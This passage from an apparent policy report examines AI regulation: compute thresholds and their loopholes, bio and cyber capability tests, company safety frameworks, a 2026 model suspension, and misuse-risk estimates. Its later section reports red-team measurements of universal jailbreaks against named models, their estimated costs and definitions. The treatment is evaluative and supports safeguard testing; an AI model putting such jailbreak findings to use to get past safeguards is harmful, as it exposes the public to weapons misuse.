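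According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. A company that passes the one-third mark has to document only its own changes and new training data.

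Many companies won't know how much compute the original developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, those that can't estimate it should use a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Few companies are likely to be affected soon. When the Commission's AI Office consulted on a draft in 2025, it assumed that no existing modification was large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk rules, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm.

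### How governments chose the numbers

The best-documented threshold is 10^23. The European Commission started from a passage in the AI Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. It then estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and seven were at or above 10^23. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of its original examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

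The reasoning behind 10^25 was less detailed. The European Commission (2024) said the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. It estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report. Until then, it set the threshold at 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. The order did not explain why it used 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) noted that no known model had passed that figure by the end of 2024. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. The order therefore never covered a publicly known finished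 model, although developers also had to report training that was planned or under way.

The factor of ten between the EU and US thresholds made a large practical difference. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, converted the thresholds into training costs. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, and guessed that the French company Mistral had already passed 10^25 with its model Mistral Large. Epoch AI later estimated that model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25. By mid-2025, its list of models above 10^25 included models from 12 developers, though the EU's rules apply only to developers that offer their models there.

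The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP match the training compute that leading developers were using when the thresholds were set, or would soon use. Nobody seems to have derived either number from an amount of harm. Choosing a threshold this way is defensible if its purpose is to select models for testing, because people know least about the abilities of the most capable models.

### What counts towards the total

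The two formulas give the compute of a single training run, but modern models are trained in several stages and often build on earlier models. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission tells developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
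| Generating private synthetic data, including data later thrown away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights become part of the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
| Training separate models that score the new model's answers | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

For the lower threshold of 10^23, only compute that directly changes the model's weights counts.

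Fine-tuning is the most disputed item. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe only pre-training, that developers would otherwise have to recalculate every time someone adapted a model, and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. The largest share they knew of for a language model was about 14%.

That figure comes from 2024, and developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The compute used for these adjustments counts under the Commission's rules. The compute used to generate the attempts appears to count too under the general rule, although the guidelines don't discuss this case. If reinforcement learning makes up a large part of a model's training, counting only pre-training compute could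 place the model below a threshold that its total compute exceeds.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, since generation needs only about two operations per parameter for each token when the model's weights don't change. The developer must count all of this compute, even if it keeps only the best tenth of the text. But it can leave out the compute used to generate data that is publicly accessible. The European Commission made this exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. As a result, a developer could lower a model's official total by publishing the data.

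### Savings that the count misses

Developers can also build on earlier work to get a more capable model for the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examined several ways of doing this and proposed corrections.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
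| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times less compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20% to 76% less compute | Allow for the saving |

The fine-tuning proposal addresses a gap in the US order, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, and argued that it had stayed below 10^26. The proposal would count the fine-tuning because it is 22% of the original compute, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The EU's rules already count a developer's own fine-tuning.

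Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. If distillation saved the full factor of ten, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match a model that took 2 × 10^25, but it would be well below the EU threshold. If the teacher's compute were counted, though, even a tiny student that had learned little would have an enormous total. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by adjusting for the compute saved.

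In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it. Suppose the total compute for such a model is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If expansion saved 20%, training the same model from scratch would have taken 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the EU threshold. If it saved 76%, training from scratch would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. A regulator would have to know how much compute expansion saved for a particular model, and it might be easier to test the model instead.

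Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The corrections would also make compute harder to calculate, although ease of calculation is one of the main reasons for using it. They are more useful as a warning that a model somewhat below the threshold may be as capable as one above it. (The two also want regulators to consider inference compute, since running a model for longer can partly replace training.)

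Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Fine-tuning is one such change, but it typically adds only 1% to the compute total. Including it in the legal count therefore makes little difference to how well that count reflects what the finished model can do.

### Does compute track danger?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case. She argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, and that capability is a poor guide to risk. Better data, better algorithms and improvements after pre-training can make a model more capable without much extra compute. The risk also depends on where people use the model and what its developer has done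 to make it safe.

Cohere's main evidence is that small models often beat larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 22 times as many parameters. But parameter count is not the same as compute. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3 8B is 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon's training took only about five times as much compute. Falcon is also older, so the comparison shows that developers became more efficient, but it is weaker evidence about how well compute ranks models released at the same time.

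Cohere also wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but it was wrong about the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Cohere has an interest in the question because it develops and sells models that such rules could cover.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of the thresholds, which is only to select models for closer scrutiny. They think the US order and the EU AI Act mostly used compute this way.

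The reply is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since a needless test costs fairly little and developers in the EU can contest the classification. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would test. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model can be near the frontier while falling well below 10^25 FLOP. The critics have not shown that DeepSeek-V3 was dangerous, but regulators relying on a compute filter had no reason to check.

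Epoch AI tested the link between compute and capability more directly by estimating several models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone, then comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly accurate given that the models' training compute ranged from less than 10^24 to almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, so the link would look weaker with older models included.

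An error of that size also matters a lot near a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model that had taken 1.5 × 10^25. The EU threshold falls between the two. An earlier DeepSeek model scored as if it had used 4.6 times its actual compute.

These results support Heim and Koessler on the broad pattern and Hooker on individual models. Compute can distinguish a leading model from one trained with a thousandth of the compute, but it can't reliably distinguish two models that differ by a factor of two or three. Both sides also rely mainly on general benchmarks, which don't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

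CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, shares Hooker's concern and warns that the EU's thresholds could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Commission can partly address this by using its power to classify models below 10^25 FLOP.

### How many models are above the thresholds

The number of models above each threshold determines how much work it creates.

| Threshold | Models known or estimated to exceed it in mid-2025 | Further possible cases |
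|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 201 | 126 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 22 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Not estimated |

All of these counts come from Epoch AI, though the first row is taken from a report by The Stack, a technology news site. The two models above 10^26 are Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The count for 10^25 had risen from about 20 at the end of 2024.

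Even these numbers are uncertain, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch rates only 9 of its 33 estimates above 10^25 as high-precision and calls 10 speculative. It could not give a figure for several models, but included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. A regulator that developers notify directly should have better information, if it can check what they report.

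The totals are certainly higher now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one.

The totals also depend on what counts as one model. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and Epoch counts the two as one model because they share the same pre-training. The Commission likewise treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. A law that counted each released version separately could require several times as many notifications for the same training runs.

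## Testing for weapons-relevant capability

After a compute filter picks out a few dozen models, someone has to determine whether any of them could help a person build a weapon. That question is too vague to test until the regulator specifies who gets the help, what task they attempt, which tools they would have without the model, and how much better they must do with it for the difference to count. A usable threshold might be that people with a biology degree but no laboratory experience complete a set task at least 1.5 times as often with the model as with the internet alone.

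Testers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen or break into a real hospital's network, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Exams and other cheap tests can cover every model above the filter. Laboratory trials come much closer to what an attacker would have to do, but a regulator could afford them for only a few models.

### Question sets

The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which measures how well a model can help someone work out why a virology experiment has failed. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it is one of a set of tests that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed with the Center for AI Safety. Götting and colleagues gathered its 322 questions and asked virologists to answer those in their own specialities with internet access. The virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3, one of the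 strongest models of the time, scored 44% and did better than 94% of them.

Later scores are hard to compare with these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) puts the Beam model among the best on the test, but its developers used only 107 of the 279 questions, those that need no images. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the average human score on those was 40%. A threshold of "better than the average expert" could therefore mean 22% or 40%, so a regulator would have to specify the exact question set and how to mark it.

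Once experts have written an exam, a computer can put a few hundred questions to a model in an afternoon. But a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not that an amateur could use it. The model may also have seen the questions, or similar ones, during training. The virology test leaves out openly hazardous material, which makes it safer to share but a less direct measure of the real danger. A low score can mean that the model refused to answer or that the testers prompted it badly.

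### Answers that experts grade

A model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. ProtocolQA, a set of questions about published laboratory procedures with errors inserted, was originally multiple-choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. For comparison, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory work answered the rewritten questions.

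Experts can also grade much longer work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists graded the plans. Participants who had only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had the model averaged 63%.

Such a trial takes days of work from scarce specialists, so the groups tend to be small. The specialists also grade written plans without testing them in a laboratory, so they may approve a plan that would fail or, if they use a checklist, mark down an unusual approach that would have worked.

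### Simulated network attacks

Cyber skills are easier to test realistically, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Part of its testing uses 95 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of them and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each solved about half.

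Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack takes dozens of steps in the right order. The UK AI Security Institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. In May 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

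Experts have to build the range, but they can reuse it for every model. After that, the main cost is computing. The UK AI Security Institute let recent models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its harder short tasks. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used all 50 million would cost $500.

A high score on a cyber range overstates the danger to a well-defended company. The model starts with access to the network, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

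A low score on ten attempts can be misleading. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten in 35% of such tests (0.9^10), and failures wouldn't deter a criminal who can make a hundred attempts. Scores can also go out of date without a new release. The institute got its May results from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it had tested before.

### Trials with human novices

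A model can do well on all these tests without making much difference to what a person can do. To measure that difference, researchers run randomised trials, assigning volunteers to work with or without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the largest known laboratory trial of this kind.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study in which 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks. Together, the tasks model reverse genetics, a standard method virologists use to produce a virus from a copy of its genes. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, and the researchers blocked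 email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert.

| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This trial would not have shown whether the models were above or below a regulatory threshold of 1.5 times.

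A bigger trial would narrow the range, but it might have to be very large. If only 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% relative increase in the success rate. For a task that 55% complete without AI, about 40 people in each group would be enough. A regulator would therefore learn more from trials of single, moderately difficult steps than from trials of the whole process.

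Even the existing trial was a large undertaking. If 153 volunteers each received $1,000 a week for eight weeks, their pay alone would come to about $1.2 million. The delay may matter more than the money, because the volunteers worked in the summer of 2025 and the AI companies had released stronger models by the time the results came out.

If the volunteers in such a trial fail, that doesn't prove the model is safe, because real attackers may have more time, more training or a team. Their success can also overstate the danger, since they had working equipment and supplies and didn't have to hide from the police.

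### The gap between answers and laboratory work

Another trial from February 2026, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had a very different outcome. Novices worked on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with access to several leading models beat those without on seven of eight problem sets and were about four times as accurate overall. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

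Much of the difference between the two trials probably comes from the tasks involved. In the laboratory, people had to handle small volumes of liquid, keep samples sterile and carry out procedures over several days. A model can describe these skills, but people mostly learn them by practice. It also can't detect a mistake that the user doesn't notice or mention.

Novices also don't get everything they could out of a model. In the computer trial, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Companies could narrow this gap without making the models more knowledgeable, for instance by having the model ask for photographs or check each step. A capability threshold based only on the 2025 laboratory results would then be too lenient.

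The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, concludes that the need for laboratories, trained staff and equipment is still a barrier to a biological attack, but a weakening one. An exam score is therefore a poor estimate of today's danger. It is still somewhat useful as a warning, because the knowledge the exam tests would become more dangerous if that barrier weakened further.

### The companies' thresholds side by side

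The three best-known company policies turn these concerns into thresholds. The versions compared here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: help for people with limited skills or means | "High": "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices with a basic technical background to create known threats | "Uplift level 1": help for actors with low to medium resources that results in added "expected harm at severe scale" | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons, and use them, with catastrophic potential |
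| Biology: new weapons | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat without human intervention | No separate threshold | Can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon |
| Cyber: first threshold | "High": automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | "Uplift level 1": enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
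| Cyber: higher threshold | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | None | None |
| Comparison for biology | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | For new weapons, for example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The biology thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's cover radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Google DeepMind also has a lower threshold for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

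For at least some thresholds, all three companies compare a new model with a fixed point in the past, so the baseline doesn't move. But none of them gives a number for "meaningful", "significantly" or "sufficient", so two evaluators could draw opposite conclusions from the same laboratory trial's estimate of 1.4 times.

The companies also differ on how much harm counts. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are far higher than those in California's SB 53, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the law without posing a risk of the level of harm that OpenAI's thresholds address.

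Anthropic leaves its thresholds open because tests specified in advance could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It stopped relying on such tests in October 2024 and now aims to make an argument from all the available evidence. This is reasonable for a company that wants to understand its own models, but outsiders can't easily check the result. A regulator could specify the parts that shouldn't change, such as the type of user, the baseline and the size of the effect, and let evaluators replace the tests as models improve.

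OpenAI's wording may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold for cyber.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators rule out a capability when they show that a model is clearly below a threshold, and rule it in when they show that the model is clearly above. For many models they can do neither, so a law has to say whether safeguards apply when the evidence is inconclusive. These models don't need safeguards if the government has to rule a danger in first, but they do if the developer has to rule it out. The models of mid-2025 are uncertain cases when judged by the laboratory trial and a threshold of 1.5 times, so they would need safeguards only under the second rule.

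Cheap tests, such as exams, are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. A model that does badly on a fair virology exam is unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through the real work, but one that does well may still be of little use to an attacker. As models improve, fewer of them fail the exams, so developers need slower and more expensive tests to rule out dangerous capabilities.

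Anthropic reached this point in May 2025. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to put stronger safeguards in place, known as ASL-3, which included filters on the model's answers and better protection of its weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards on 22 May. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. The rise from 25% to 63% in the graded plans was part of the evidence.

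OpenAI went through both stages with Astra in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It tightened security and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. By acting on the first finding, OpenAI had the extra security in place 25 days sooner than if it had waited for the second.

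A weakness of the precautionary default is that eventually nobody may be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If no leading model can be shown to fall below a threshold, the threshold no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. The default therefore suits safeguards much better than bans, because a government should have to show that a model is dangerous before banning it.

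### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute measured a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, slightly above the 68.6% figure it published alongside its later results for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones.

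Anthropic gave access to the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold, and no federal law required the restriction.

Two months later, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive over two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Export controls normally restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad, but under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive, from the Commerce Department, covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign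 employees.

Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models, such as Mythos Preview, were unaffected. The directive contained no details of the security concern, but Anthropic thought the government believed it had learned of a way to get around safeguards. The two models stayed off until 30 June, 18 days after the order.

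The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept access while a German hospital's security team lost it.

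### What an advance threshold would have changed

If Congress had passed a law in 2025 requiring safeguards and government testing for any model that completes a range like The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold in April. The law might have changed little in that case, since Anthropic restricted access anyway. But it would also have covered GPT-5.5, which completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts when the institute first tested it, and any later model from a less cautious company.

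The threshold would have made more difference in June. Officials would have had to identify the test or safeguard the models had failed, and Anthropic could have fixed the problem or contested the finding. Officials could also have restricted the models' cyber abilities for all unvetted users, American or foreign, and left all other uses available, such as writing letters or analysing sales.

A capability threshold would probably not have prevented the emergency. As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned that someone could bypass the model's safeguards, and a capability test does not measure that risk. Regulators would still need the power to act quickly and a separate standard for how well safeguards must hold.

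Restrictions on a few companies also wouldn't keep these abilities scarce for long. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber skills, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. The institute cautions that this trend doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a threshold will have given defenders some months to repair their software.

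Governments would find a similar emergency in biology harder to handle. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that the cyber threshold was comparatively well defined because experts had spent years describing the milestones leading to it. Biological capability is harder to observe and measure, and a pathogen can spread by itself. SecureBio concludes that improvising would be far more dangerous in biology. The argument is persuasive because a cyber range can show a complete attack in simulation, while the best biological trial produced an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

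### Models trained on biological data

Some AI models learn from DNA, proteins or the structure of molecules instead of text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, for example, or to design a drug. These models are of little use to a novice, who wouldn't know what to do with the output. The worry is that a trained scientist could use one to make a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature, so trials with novices are a poor measure of the models' risk.

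President Biden's revoked order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined which models this could affect. The EU's threshold of 10^23 would not normally cover a model that can only work with DNA, because it applies to general-purpose models.

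A separate threshold makes sense because biological models are much smaller than leading chatbots. One of the largest, Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 22 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator who applied only the thresholds for general models would not examine the model.

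Compute is a weaker guide to danger for biological models than for general ones, though. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. A far smaller model trained on those viruses could be more dangerous than Evo 2 and still fall below the 10^23 threshold. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks. The large models also had trouble predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and did poorly on cases unlike their training data.

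*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes that regulators consider data as well as compute, starting with two groups of models: those trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological data, and those trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. Evo 2 would need 45 times as much compute to reach 10^26 operations, so for now the second group would matter more. To identify models in that group, regulators would have to list the sensitive data, and the list could direct attackers to the data they need.

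Fine-tuning makes enforcement harder. Of the 1,196 models covered in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 253 are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and about 23% have open weights. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on virus data with 1% of its original compute would take about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well below a 10^23 threshold if the law counted only the new training. A rule based on data would cover the modified model regardless of compute, provided the regulator found out about it.

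A low compute threshold would also burden many harmless projects. Nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's database are for protein engineering or small-molecule design, both routine in medicine and industry. Requiring developers of these models to report their training data and run a short test would be easier to justify than requiring a licence. Testers should also examine biological models together with general ones, because a chatbot that can operate a specialist tool could make it useful to people who lack the training to run it themselves.

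## Estimating how easily a model can be misused

A capability test shows what a model could help someone do, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way. A strong model behind good safeguards may contribute to fewer attacks than a weaker one that anyone can download.

### The parts of misuse potential

Misuse potential is the harm that people can be expected to cause deliberately with a model. It depends on what the model can do, who has access to it, how well its safeguards hold, how many people would try to misuse it, and what those people could do without the model. The last factor is needed to work out the marginal risk, which is the risk that the model adds.

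Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide the problem similarly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also include a society's ability to withstand attacks, so the same model could exceed the threshold in one society but not another. That is awkward for a national regulator, because a downloadable model reaches countries with both good and bad defences.

We can add access and safeguards to the earlier invented example, which had 5 attempted biological attacks a year, a 0.2% chance of success without AI, 10,000 deaths per successful attack and a limit of 50 added expected deaths a year. Models A and B have the same scores on every capability test, and both triple the success rate of attackers who get their full help. Model C is weaker and raises their success rate by half. A runs on its developer's servers, while anyone can download B and C.

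| | Model A (hosted) | Model B (open-weight) | Model C (open-weight, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor by which it multiplies the success rate | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Attackers who can get access | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those who get past the safeguards | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Added expected deaths a year | 16 | 180 | 45 |
| Within the limit of 50? | Yes | No | Yes |

For model A, the calculation is:

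5 attempts × 80% × 10% × 0.2% × (3 − 1) × 10,000 deaths = 16

Models A and B have equal test scores but are on opposite sides of the threshold. Model C is within the limit but adds almost three times as many deaths as the stronger model A. If the easy download led attackers to make one more attempt a year, C would exceed the limit too. All 29 expected deaths from that attempt would count, because it would not have happened without the model, and C's figure would rise to 74.

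The same limit therefore implies different capability thresholds for different kinds of release. With these numbers, an open-weight model reaches the limit of 50 deaths when it makes attackers about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, while a hosted model reaches it at 7.25 times. The hosted model's threshold depends heavily on its safeguards. If half of the attackers with access got past them instead of a tenth, the threshold would fall to 2.25 times.

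### Measuring how well safeguards hold

Determined attackers can usually get past a model's safeguards, so testers measure how much effort it takes. They look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer a wide range of requests it is supposed to refuse, and record the hours of expert work or the money needed to find one.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But when it tested two models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long in the newer one. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

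In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost of misusing a model. In July 2026, they tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one by random search |
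|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the last two models, the researchers could calculate only a minimum cost, and they put the overall difference between models at more than a hundredfold. The tests covered only common, accessible techniques, so the zeros don't mean that the models are secure.

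A cost of $58 would not deter anyone serious about an attack. Timm and colleagues also point out that a terrorist refused by one model can try another. The public's protection therefore depends largely on which model has the weakest safeguards among those of similar ability.

Safeguards can also improve in one field but not in others. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other fields. An average across fields would hide this, so a safeguard threshold should apply to each field separately.

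The result also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues require a technique to work more than 75% of the time in at least one field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) requires participants to get detailed answers to all eight target questions, each scoring at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. A technique that worked on seven of the eight questions would fail this standard but could meet Timm and colleagues' standard.

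Hours of testing can also mislead. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes multiplying each tester's hours by one factor for independence and another for access. Full access to the model's weights counts as 1.0, and question-only access counts as 0.2. If the testers are equally independent, 1,000 hours with question-only access would count for less than 300 hours with full access. The paper calls these factors placeholders. The total measures how thoroughly people have tested the model, not how well it withstood the tests, so a safeguard that failed in the first hour could still accumulate thousands of hours.

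A regulator could combine these ideas by requiring that independent experts with a stated level of access fail to find a universal jailbreak within, for example, 500 hours. It would also need to check how quickly the developer notices and fixes jailbreaks. The first attacker may need weeks to find one, but if they publish it, the next attacker can use it within minutes.

Testing should also include ordinary users, because safeguards can let dangerous material through without any jailbreak. In the 2026 trial of novices working on biology problems at a computer, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

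### Estimating access, attempts and alternatives

A developer that hosts its model can count accounts and see which countries they come from, but this count leaves out people who use stolen or resold access. For an open-weight model, the number of downloads is a poor measure of how many people have the model, because anyone with a copy can share it.

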